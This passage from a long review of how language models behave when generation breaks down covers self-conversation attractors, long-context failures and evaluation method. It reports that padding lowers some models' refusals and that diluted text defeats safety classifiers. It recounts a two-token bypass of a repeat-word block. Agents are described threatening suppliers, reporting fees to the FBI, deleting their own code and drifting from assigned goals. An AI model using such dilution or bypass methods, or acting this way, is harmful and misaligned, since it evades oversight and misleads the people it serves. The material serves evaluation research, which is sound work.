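Ko and Geiping's checks support the weaker claim that models differ in a repeatable way. The models' paths still separated when two neutral discussants replaced the supporter and opposer. Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the repeats finished in similar regions. A second embedding program gave similar overall results.

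When different models debated each other, their end points were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. Ko and Geiping measured each model's "pull", which is how far it moved towards its partner. If A ends at 0 and B ends at 10 when each debates itself, and A ends at 3 when it debates B, then A's pull is 0.3. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67.

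Chance alone can produce a large pull. If all three end points were random draws from the same distribution, the average pull would be 0.5, because the third point would be equally likely to fall on either side of the midpoint. The differences between models are more convincing. Haiku pulled Gemini 2.5 Flash towards itself much more than Gemini pulled Haiku. Gemini's own end points were more tightly grouped, so random scatter would tend to produce the opposite result.

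### Style or values?

An embedding reflects everything in a text, including its tone and format. With the subject averaged out, a model that always closes with a poetic paragraph will have different embeddings from one that closes with bullet points, even if the two models agree about the death penalty. We can't infer from the distance between them which would lie to a user.

Ko and Geiping also asked each model after every turn how strongly it agreed with six statements about the subject. With Grok 4.1, the embeddings of the supporter's and opposer's messages became similar, but their stated positions stayed apart. With Gemini and the GPT models, similar embeddings went with softer positions. Embeddings can therefore track opinions in some models, but they aren't a reliable measure of opinion. Even the questionnaire records only the opinions a model states while playing a part in a debate.

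A direct test would be to have another program rewrite all the final messages in the same plain style and embed them again. If the messages still separated by model, the difference would be in what the models were arguing.

Some habits can be identified without embeddings. A language model scored each message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku made the most comments about the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the next highest model scored 0.12. Other models also made more of these comments when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. In Anthropic's tests, which used a different setting, Haiku 4.5 was the only model that mostly talked about the conversation, and it did so half the time. Two teams found the same habit using different prompts and measures, which is good evidence of a stable disposition. However, this is a disposition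 about how the model converses, which is very different from honesty or a desire for power.

All the debates also became friendlier. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and the rebuttal score fell from 0.16 to 0.06, even though the two sides started with opposing instructions.

### A small bias, repeated

The best-known explanation of the bliss comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). He compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce the result, and so on hundreds of times. A bias too slight to notice in any one picture builds up until the image is a grotesque caricature. Alexander suggests that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious also made its character a bit like a hippie's. In his account, this bias doesn't show when someone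 asks about flatworm genetics, but when two copies talk without a set topic, each responds to the other's bias and adds its own, so the bias grows.

The increase compounds like interest. If each turn makes spiritual language 5% more common than the turn before, it becomes 1.05^30, or about 4.3, times as common after 30 turns. After seven turns it is only 1.4 times as common, which fits the finding that copies allowed to stop at that point rarely reached the bliss.

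But if spiritual language began as 2% of the text, growing 4.3 times would bring it to less than 9% after 30 turns. To reach half the text, it would have to grow by about 11% a turn, which is no longer a slight tilt. The explanation also works only if each copy builds on what the other has just written. If every reply returned to Claude's usual mix of subjects, the increases would not compound.

Bowman thinks Alexander's account is about right. Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, expected two copies to go to some extreme but was surprised that it was so overwhelmingly this one. In the interview, neither has a firm explanation, though Fish suggests this tendency might be subtly stronger than the rest. But a subtle lead shouldn't displace everything else, even after compounding. If two tendencies start out equal, one that grows by 5% a turn ends up only about a third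 stronger after 30 turns than one that grows by 4%. Either the lead is larger than it looks in a single reply, or something in the conversation makes the leading subject displace the others.

### Why the conversations go quiet

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out a bigger problem. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just said, the conversation should become more and more manic. Instead it turns calm, then ends in blank messages and perhaps a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that simple reinforcement would predict ever deeper philosophy, and that the phase changes remain puzzling.

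Alexander's account can still hold if the trait being amplified changes during the conversation. If the copies start to match each other's brevity and each message is 10% shorter than the last, a 400-word message shrinks to about 17 words in 30 turns. But if the account allows excitement to be amplified in one phase and brevity in the next, it needs to predict in advance when each will happen, and so far nobody has used it to do that.

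A second explanation is that any conversation without fresh input becomes more predictable. The copies share a style and a subject, so their messages grow alike until a near-repetition is the most likely thing to write next. Greedy decoding gets stuck in loops in much the same way, but with tokens instead of whole messages. Growing predictability would explain silence, emoji and GPT-5.2's slogans equally well. The survey's transcripts provide some rough support. A reader compressed the files, and repetitive text compresses better. Nearly all the files of copies talking to themselves shrank to about a ninth of their size or less, while those of two different models shrank only to between a third and a quarter. The comparison is crude because longer files usually compress better too. The explanation also doesn't account for why Claude passed through Sanskrit on the way and GPT-5.2 through version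 numbers.

The conversation may also be over, leaving the models with nothing more to say. Copies of Opus 4 that could leave did so after about seven turns, having thanked each other. Those that couldn't had to write 23 more messages after the point where they might have stopped. Copies of Mythos Preview spend many of their last turns saying that this message will be their last, then answering the reply.

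Mythos Preview also winds down when it isn't talking to another copy of itself. When a user sent it only the word "hi", over and over, it responded with puzzlement for about seven turns, then invented serial stories that grew for 50 to 100 turns, with casts of ducks, snails and a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji. The user gave the model no mood to exaggerate, so having nothing new to respond to seems to be enough to make its replies dwindle, though it could still see and build on its own earlier messages.

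### Does the model want to go there?

Another reading is that the copies talk about consciousness and bliss because Claude likes to. They have no user to please, so they choose the subject themselves. Anthropic also showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, and it described them as joyful and said that such conversations should continue.

That is weak evidence, because calling a state joyful is different from steering towards it, and a model trained to be warm will probably describe its own transcripts warmly. The early exits are stronger evidence, and they mostly suggest that the copies weren't seeking the bliss, since they could have stayed for it but left. Their conversations do fit a milder preference for discussing consciousness, which came up in the first few turns whether or not they could leave. Researchers could test whether this is a preference or a habit by, for example, letting a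 copy choose between continuing the discussion and doing a task that it usually picks over others.

Some people instead think attractors are a return to the base model that happens once the conversation has moved far enough from anything in post-training. Conversations between copies of OLMo saved at different points in its training are a partial test of this. During supervised fine-tuning, the copies mostly got stuck exchanging identical offers of help. After preference training, they wrote coding tutorials and fantasy stories. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations ended in serene exchanges of a few words and a plant emoji. If the serenity came from the base model, it should have been most common early, before most of the post-training. Five conversations per version is very few, but the trend was in the opposite direction.

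GPT-4o's conversations fit the idea of several characters better. When a user ran about 30 self-conversations with ordinary openings, most ended in repetitive bullet points about technology. Another user paired a plain copy of GPT-4o with one already playing a mystical persona, and the plain copy soon began writing about sanctuaries and sacred stillness too. The same weights ended up in very different places depending on the partner's manner. The mystical conversation resembles the prose that Llama and Gemma wrote when Lu and colleagues pushed them away from the Assistant. Tracking an open model's position on the Assistant Axis through a few hundred self-conversations would show whether the copies leave the Assistant persona or stay in it and keep agreeing with each other.

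## What fails first in very long contexts

Thirty turns of self-conversation take up only a small part of a modern context window. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor, can fill the window several times over in one job. The term "context overflow" loosely covers three different problems that arise then, and each should affect the Assistant persona differently.

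The software may cut off or summarise the oldest text, which often includes the instructions. The Assistant character should persist, because post-training built it into the weights and every new message comes with turn markers. The model would lose whatever was specific to the conversation, such as an assigned character or a rule against deleting files.

Tokens may also be further apart than they were in most of the training text. They are all still in the context, but the network was rarely trained to connect tokens that far apart. This could disrupt any part of the computation, so the Assistant would probably become less competent or less coherent rather than turn into another well-formed character.

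The remaining problem is dilution, in which the model has to attend to everything else in the context as well as an important sentence. As the text grows, an instruction at the start will probably lose influence, and the model will probably act more like whatever character the rest of the text suggests. That could be the Assistant if the rest is a series of recipe requests, but other text could suggest something much odder.

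### Rules lost in summaries

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in agents, where a summary written by the model replaces the full history. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. It could not copy the original, use the internet or just wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

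Summarizing earlier and more often hardly changed the scores of the two models with million-token windows. An agent can reread its own files to see what it has built, but the rules existed only in the context. In real programming sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round of summarising and 10% after five, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep them.

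*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that were deleted when the context was summarized from rules that are still in the context but have lost influence. Anyone reading the transcript of a long run should check which kind of rule the agent broke before drawing conclusions about the model, because breaking a deleted rule doesn't show that the agent has become less willing to follow rules.

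### The cost of distance

Putting distance between the facts of a problem and the question about them can lower a model's accuracy, even when nothing competes for its attention. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by inserting filler between the two. When the filler brought the text to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

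Performance still fell when the team replaced the filler with blank space. They then blocked attention to the filler altogether, so that the model processed the same words as in the short version, only further apart. Performance fell by a similar amount, at lengths well within the advertised context window.

These models are old, and the results for the stronger ones were less consistent. When the filler was blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, Gemini improved on school mathematics, and Claude 3.5 lost up to 67.6 points on the exam questions.

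### Refusals under padding

Refusals are a better test of trained behaviour than exam questions. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks, such as spreading disinformation, and harmless ones. Both kinds needed several calls to simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that difficulty wouldn't hide the effect of context length.

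They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia and textbook material related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. The table shows the results for increasing amounts of random padding placed after the task.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
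|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |

Grok has two figures because the paper's abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section says that the rate halved.

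Grok refused less in very long contexts, but it also became unable to do the tasks, harmful or harmless, with the sharpest drop in performance between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. The fall in refusals therefore may not mean that its safety training was wearing off. A user who got past its refusals this way would have gained very little.

More refusals may not mean more caution either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A model that has lost track of its task may reply that it can't help, and a judge could count that as a refusal. Some refusals also came after the agent had used a tool, and in Grok these late refusals became relatively more common as the padding grew.

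Padding after the task did more damage than padding before it in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, the two models for which the team compared both positions. Padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the agent has to act on them. The team suggests that such long gaps are uncommon in training, which would fit the result from Du and colleagues. Dilution would explain the difference less well, since the amount of padding was the same in both positions.

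### Safety classifiers

Many products also run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 of these by hiding a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text. As the whole text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The drop was only 15 points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B but 86 for WildGuard-7B, which caught almost nothing at the longest length. The classifiers' accuracy on harmless text barely changed.

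To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the team also tested texts made entirely of copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68% on these texts, and from 76% to 25% on the Wikipedia texts. Length alone therefore lowered detection by about 18 points, and dilution accounts for most of the rest of the drop in the Wikipedia texts. The true effect of length may be somewhat larger, because hundreds of copies give a classifier many more chances to detect the harm.

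In the six classifiers the team examined internally, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five. Removing everything except the passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equally short piece of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%, so the improvement didn't come just from shortening the text. Boosting attention to the passage also raised detection, but by at most 6.4 points.

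A classifier has no Assistant persona to lose, so these results aren't evidence about character. They do show that a long context can disable a filter without changing the chat model. Hadeliya and colleagues reached their models through outside services and couldn't rule out that some refusals came from such filters. Grok's refusal rate could therefore have fallen partly because a filter stopped detecting harmful requests.

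### Agents that lose their goal

In goal drift, an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models ran a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then received emails and news articles that argued for the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

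The drift score compares an agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior without pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2. With a plain system prompt, all four models drifted, scoring 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced the drift substantially. Agents could be persuaded to abandon either goal, which is hard to explain if they had a single hidden goal that emerged as the instructions lost influence.

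In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the other goal for a while and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after more than 90,000 tokens, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading.

Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt wasn't the main cause. Any fading from the repetition evidently didn't carry over to the text after it. When they instead replaced the agent's past actions with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of such examples. They conclude that agents mostly copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense buys no stocks, which counts as maximum drift in this test even though the agent hasn't adopted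 another goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the test.

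The takeover runs all continued a single GPT-4o mini transcript, so a different transcript might give different results. They still support the idea that agents copy what is in the context. Better training had made the models resistant to persuasion, but many of them still made similar decisions when the context contained a record of bad ones.

### Breakdowns in long runs

The strangest transcripts come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had each model run a simulated vending machine business five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

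In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its stock as delivered when it hadn't arrived. It declared the business closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When automatic reminders told it to continue, it replied with legal notices and eventually said the business was metaphysically impossible. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

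Most of these breakdowns began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. It mistook the resulting error for a serious problem, and each message built on the last. The reminders were identical and corrected nothing, much like the repeated "hi" that led Claude Mythos Preview to invent serial stories.

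The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, but losing older text doesn't seem to have triggered their breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's window filled with the average day on which its sales stopped, and the correlation across nine models was only 0.167. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. Nine averages are too few to rule out an effect of length, but the transcripts suggest that an uncorrected mistake was the trigger.

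All the models Backlund and Petersson tested had runs that went wrong, but they don't give a breakdown rate, and most of the models date from 2024. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports rates for ten open models on 396 tasks. "Meltdowns" occurred in up to 19% of runs, with the highest rates among the strongest models.

The 19% figure depends heavily on how the team detects a meltdown. They calculate the entropy of an agent's tool use over five steps, which is zero if the agent used one tool throughout and highest if it used a different tool each time. A sudden rise to a high value counts as a meltdown. But an agent stuck repeating one tool call has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses a failure that the team's own definition includes. It may also count a capable agent that has just switched to a more varied plan, and the team attributes the high rates to ambitious strategies.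 The 19% is therefore a rate of scattered tool use, and Sonnet's letters to the FBI might not have counted.

### Lost training or a different tendency?

In long contexts, refusals fell in Grok but rose about eightfold in GPT-4.1-nano. This is evidence against the idea that long contexts undo the effects of post-training and return every system to the same kind of base model. Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, so if that idea were right, refusals should have fallen in both models.

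Someone who thinks breakdown uncovers a model's underlying dispositions could reply that these differ between models. In that case, each model should at least shift in the same direction whatever the padding contains. Hadeliya and colleagues published refusal rates only for random tokens, so their results can't settle this. But the models' scores on harmful tasks show that the padding's content can matter. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks, whereas Grok's scores for all four kinds of padding converged between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

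The refusal rates may have shifted in opposite directions simply because both models could no longer tell what they had been asked to do and drifted towards a middling rate. If Grok's rate halved, it fell from 80% to about 40%, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose from 5% to about the same level. GPT-4.1-nano's results at 800,000 tokens fit this explanation, because its scores on harmful and harmless tasks had become similar. The explanation is less convincing if Grok's rate instead fell to 10%.

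Long conversations also don't generally remove the default Assistant persona, even when the quality of the model's answers declines. In role-play experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, with conversations of up to 110,000 tokens, models gradually stopped playing their assigned characters and returned to the Assistant. During everyday tasks, their answers to general instructions also eventually got worse, whether or not they had been assigned a character.

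Gemini's spirals of self-criticism look more like a different tendency taking over. In August 2025, PC Gamer described a coding session in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug, announced a mental breakdown and wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) mentions another user's session in which Gemini called itself a fool and deleted the code it had written. Logan Kilpatrick of Google called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug". These reports are anecdotes, and although a loop could explain the repetition, it doesn't explain why the repeated sentence was self-critical.

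Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured the tendency by giving nine models puzzles and questions and rejecting every answer. Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight turns on impossible puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, reached a score of at least 5. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%. Eight turns is a short conversation, so repeated rejection can produce the spiral without a long context.

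The team also had base and post-trained models continue the same half-finished replies. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar levels of distress. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From a neutral start, the post-trained Gemma became highly distressed in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model. Post-training therefore produces most of the self-loathing, which is the opposite of what the uncovering view predicts.

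Preference training on only 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers cut Gemma's rate of highly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions unlike those in the training data. But when the retrained model was started in the middle of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly distressed. No model tested this way recovered consistently. A model that rarely starts these spirals may still continue one that is already in its context.

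## Should this behaviour count in alignment evaluations?

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Anyone who runs one on Gemma after its retraining to stay calm has to decide whether to report how rarely it becomes distressed from a normal start or how often it continues distress already in its context. The first figure is close to what users will see. Few users will reach the state described by the second, but the retraining didn't fix the model's behaviour there.

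### What ordinary tests miss

The best argument for including breakdowns in alignment evaluations is that ordinary tests have missed serious problems. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have ranked gpt-3.5-turbo the safest model in Nasr and colleagues' comparison, and would have missed the training data it recited when told to repeat a word. Around a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of them had noticed how often it could leak training data. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing the base model and the finished product as well as the aligned model.

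Some conditions in which generation breaks down have also become part of normal work. Agents fill their context windows several times in one job, and developers connect models to each other with nobody reading the messages between them. Howard and colleagues mention using high temperatures to write stories and to sample several varied solutions to one problem, which are then combined. Endless repetition is the exception, since users rarely request it unintentionally.

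Average scores can also hide a model's worst behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

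Part of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will manage that only 89% of the time. Errors compound in the same way when an agent takes hundreds of steps, so the lower figure is more useful to anyone who plans to leave a model unsupervised.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in earlier trials, so the 86% isn't an everyday success rate. The questions are short and ordinary, and nothing in the test resembles a breakdown in generation. The result supports measuring a model's worst behaviour, which isn't necessarily its strangest behaviour.

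Their method of building the test is useful for people who collect breakdowns, though. They started with social media posts of models failing at something elementary, identified the skill each failure involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. Researchers could likewise use a screenshot of a strange reply to decide what to test, then write new prompts to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

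### What can go wrong with a breakdown test

Critics doubt that breakdown tests measure what people think they measure. Scoring is the most basic difficulty, because most scoring rules are designed for text that makes sense.

Xie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal unless it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, so a page of gibberish counts as a refusal, whereas Howard and colleagues would count it as a lost refusal because they require refusals to be coherent. A model that produces gibberish for half of a set of harmful requests and coherently declines the rest would score 100% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Each rule suits its purpose, but neither score is enough on its own to measure how cautious a model is when generation breaks down.

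*AILuminate* (2025), from MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that runs AI benchmarks, describes a similar problem in a small pilot study with images. Some open models appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request, not because they had recognised it as unsafe. Almost any model could likewise appear safe by accident when its generation breaks down.

Settings are another weak point. To make outputs as predictable as possible, *I-WebGenBench* (2026) ran each model at the lowest temperature its provider allowed. That was 0 for most models, but 0.6 for Qwen-3.5 and 1 for Kimi-K2.5, and GPT-5.4 had no temperature setting at all, so the models weren't all tested under the same conditions. Repeating a test can also be hard. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested two Gemini 3 models on physics questions at a temperature of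 0.7, then again at Google's recommended 1.0. The gap between the two models shrank but didn't close. However, Google had retired one of them in the meantime, so the second run had to use its successor.

The choice of measure can matter even more. Anthropic first reported that 90% to 100% of Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself turned to consciousness. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a later round of tests in which consciousness was still the same model's most common topic but dominated only about 35% of conversations. The later figure includes only conversations where consciousness was the main topic, which may explain most of the difference.

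Ordinary tests have the same faults, as people who favour breakdown tests can fairly point out, though on a smaller scale. Rewording a request changes refusal rates even when generation hasn't broken down, and MLCommons names mistakes by its automatic judges as the largest source of error in its own benchmark. But a judge that misreads incoherent text does little damage when one reply in a thousand is incoherent, and much more when most replies are, as may happen at high temperature or in a very long context.

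### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

Critics also worry that developers could improve their scores by training the model to avoid the behaviour in the test, or by blocking the prompts that trigger it, without fixing the cause.

Nasr and colleagues describe this risk with a distinction from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could attack, and an exploit is an attack that uses the flaw to do harm. A website has a vulnerability if it pastes whatever visitors type straight into a database command. A visitor who enters a username containing an instruction to delete the table of users has found an exploit. The owner can block this attack with a filter that rejects any text containing "drop table", the words that delete a table. But the site still pastes text into commands, so another visitor can look for a different wording.

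The exploit in the ChatGPT case was a request to repeat a word forever. Nasr and colleagues identify two vulnerabilities behind it: language models can diverge, and they memorise training data. Teaching a model to decline such requests, or filtering them out, does not fix either vulnerability.

Later events confirmed this. OpenAI blocked prompts that repeated a single token, and Breitenbach and Wood got around the block with two-token phrases. Yona and colleagues' patch to the sink neurons goes further by repairing a cause of divergence in open models, but the memorised text stays in the weights. Another method could still extract it, as further training did with GPT-4. Removing the second vulnerability would mean getting the model to memorise less.

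Patches are still worth having, because a filter that stops most leaks leaves most of the people whose phone numbers are in the training data better off. Testers can make superficial patches less rewarding by keeping some prompts secret and trying new variants after each repair. MLCommons periodically refreshes its prompts and can ban developers who break its rules, including one against tuning a model to refuse selectively on the topics in the test.

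A patch does more harm when the behaviour is used as evidence about dispositions, because it can remove the evidence without changing the disposition. If a developer trained a model to say goodbye after five turns of talking to itself, the transcripts would contain no spiritual bliss, whether or not the underlying tendency had changed.

### Three uses of a result

Much of the argument over breakdowns arises because people use the same result for several purposes. A tester may treat the result as a hazard in itself, as a measure of robustness, or as evidence about the model's dispositions, and each use needs different support.

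Treating the behaviour as a hazard requires the least explanation of its cause, because a leaked phone number harms its owner whether a faulty circuit or a malicious character produced it. The size of the hazard depends on how bad the behaviour is and how often it happens. That frequency depends on both how often people encounter breakdowns and what the model does during them.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 enters some regime, and the model prints private data in 5% of those conversations. If the service handles a billion conversations, 10,000 enter the regime and the model prints private data in 500 of them. That is enough to justify a repair. If the model printed strings of emoji instead, those 500 cases would be a curiosity.

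The example also helps set priorities. A different fault that leaked data in one in a million ordinary conversations would cause about 1,000 leaks on the same service, twice as many, even though its rate is far below 5%. But the figure of one in 100,000 applies only to people who enter the regime by accident. An attacker enters it on purpose, and a script that made 10,000 attempts would cause another 500 leaks.

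Robustness is how far conditions can move from normal before a model's behaviour changes. Measuring it requires testing every model under the same conditions and scoring the results soundly, but it does not require a theory of the model's goals. For example, Pythia 1.4B diverged far more often than OPT 1.3B, which is informative whether divergence is an escape, a fault or a change of character. Grok's falling refusal rate in long contexts is also a loss of robustness, regardless of how confused the model had become.

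A test result is evidence about a model's dispositions only if we can use it to infer how the model behaves in conditions other than the one tested. The processes that produce the model's behaviour in ordinary use must still be at work during the test, and the behaviour must distinguish models that have the disposition from models that don't.

A frequent behaviour can fail that last requirement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all models have a hidden wish for power. Models with the wish write something menacing in 6% of breakdowns, and models without it do so in 5%, because both were trained on the same science fiction. One menacing text raises the probability that a model has the wish from 50% to only 55% (0.06 divided by 0.11). If models without the wish wrote something menacing in only 0.1% of breakdowns, the same text would raise the probability to 98%. None of the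 experiments on repetition, temperature or self-conversation measured both rates.

The behaviour can therefore serve the first two uses without serving the third. ChatGPT's leak exposed real people's contact details and showed that the model was easy to push out of its normal behaviour, but it was poor evidence about ordinary conversations. The reverse can also happen. Claude's bliss harmed nobody, but it also appeared in tests where the model had a task to do, so it revealed something about the model's tendencies.

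Alignment evaluations should include breakdowns as hazards and as tests of robustness. They should treat a breakdown as evidence about a model's dispositions only when a tester has shown that it is linked to the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

### What benchmarks and developers do now

Early safety benchmarks kept randomness to a minimum. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (April 2024) set the temperature at 0.01, very close to greedy decoding, and limited replies to 500 tokens. The low temperature made results easier to repeat, but it also hid replies that users would sometimes get at normal settings. To avoid overstating safety, the benchmark gave each model the lowest of its grades on seven kinds of hazard, but it did not look for the model's worst reply.

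Its successor, AILuminate, dropped the fixed low temperature. MLCommons now requires tests to use the settings that users get by default or that the vendor clearly recommends. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the temperature and the system prompt are parts of the product, and changing either one creates a different system for the purposes of the benchmark. A grade earned at T = 1 therefore does not apply to the same model at T = 2.

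Version 1.0 of AILuminate used single prompts, so it did not test long conversations, and it left out expert attackers. MLCommons acknowledged that such a benchmark can fail by having too few prompts to find rare but critical events. The top grade allows unsafe replies to at most 0.1% of prompts, and confirming a rate that low takes many samples. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a tester would still have a 5% chance of seeing no unsafe reply in 3,000 tries. The benchmarks now include deliberate attacks, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists a standard for agents as work in progress.

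Developers test longer interactions themselves and publish the results in system cards. Several of Anthropic's cover self-conversation, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, more to study dispositions than to find hazards. Nautilus quotes Anthropic's description of the 2025 patterns as "preferences that may exist independent from interactions with human users". The transcripts alone are not enough to support that description, although "may" allows for other explanations.

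Tests for ordinary harms can also give different results in longer conversations. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single requests, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. Over several turns it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations, so neither set of results would have predicted the other.

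Anthropic also distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects. This is a good reason to test many unusual contexts, but a breakdown in generation is only one kind, and a model could do the most damage in fluent, realistic contexts.

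### What a careful report would contain

Most disputes over breakdown transcripts would be shorter if the people who published them gave six things.

1. The exact input and settings, including the chat template and system prompt. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) is a good example from another subject. It gives the wording of all 300 queries, the model name sent to each provider, the dates of collection and the parameters left at the provider's default. A checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) adds numerical precision, stop sequences and penalties that discourage repetition. Such a penalty makes a token less likely each time it appears, so a test of endless repetition is meaningless unless readers know whether it was on. The version of the checklist in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*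 (2026) also covers whether the model saw one continuous conversation or separate prompts.

2. Several runs with different random seeds, and the number of runs that showed nothing odd. Howard and colleagues used ten seeds at each temperature, which is plenty for a behaviour that appears half the time but far too few for a rare one.

3. The same test on the base model. Without it, nobody can tell whether post-training increased the behaviour, as it did with Gemma's distress, or reduced it. For most commercial models only the developer can run this comparison, because outsiders have no access to the base version.

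4. A filter for coherence, with the number of outputs it removed. Filtering creates a problem of its own, because the remaining outputs may be very unusual. With Llama-3.1-8B's default sampling rule at T = 2, for example, a filter would have kept three replies in 10,000. A report should give the rate of the behaviour among all replies as well as among the coherent ones.

5. The probability of the output at the temperature that users get.

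6. A check against ordinary use. The same model should face a milder version of the situation at normal settings, and ideally so should several other models.

The fifth item takes some calculation. Suppose a researcher draws N samples at T = 2 and some of them show the behaviour. For each of those, let w be the probability of the whole reply at T = 1 divided by its probability at T = 2. Then

estimated rate at T = 1 = (sum of w over the samples that show the behaviour) / N

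If 20 of 1,000 samples at T = 2 show the behaviour, the raw rate is 2%. If each of those 20 is a hundred times less likely at T = 1, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the estimated rate at T = 1 is 0.02%. The estimate becomes unreliable for long replies, where a few samples with large weights can dominate the sum. Even a rough estimate would stop readers from mistaking the rate at T = 2 for how often they are likely to see the behaviour.

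### Tests that leave the model working

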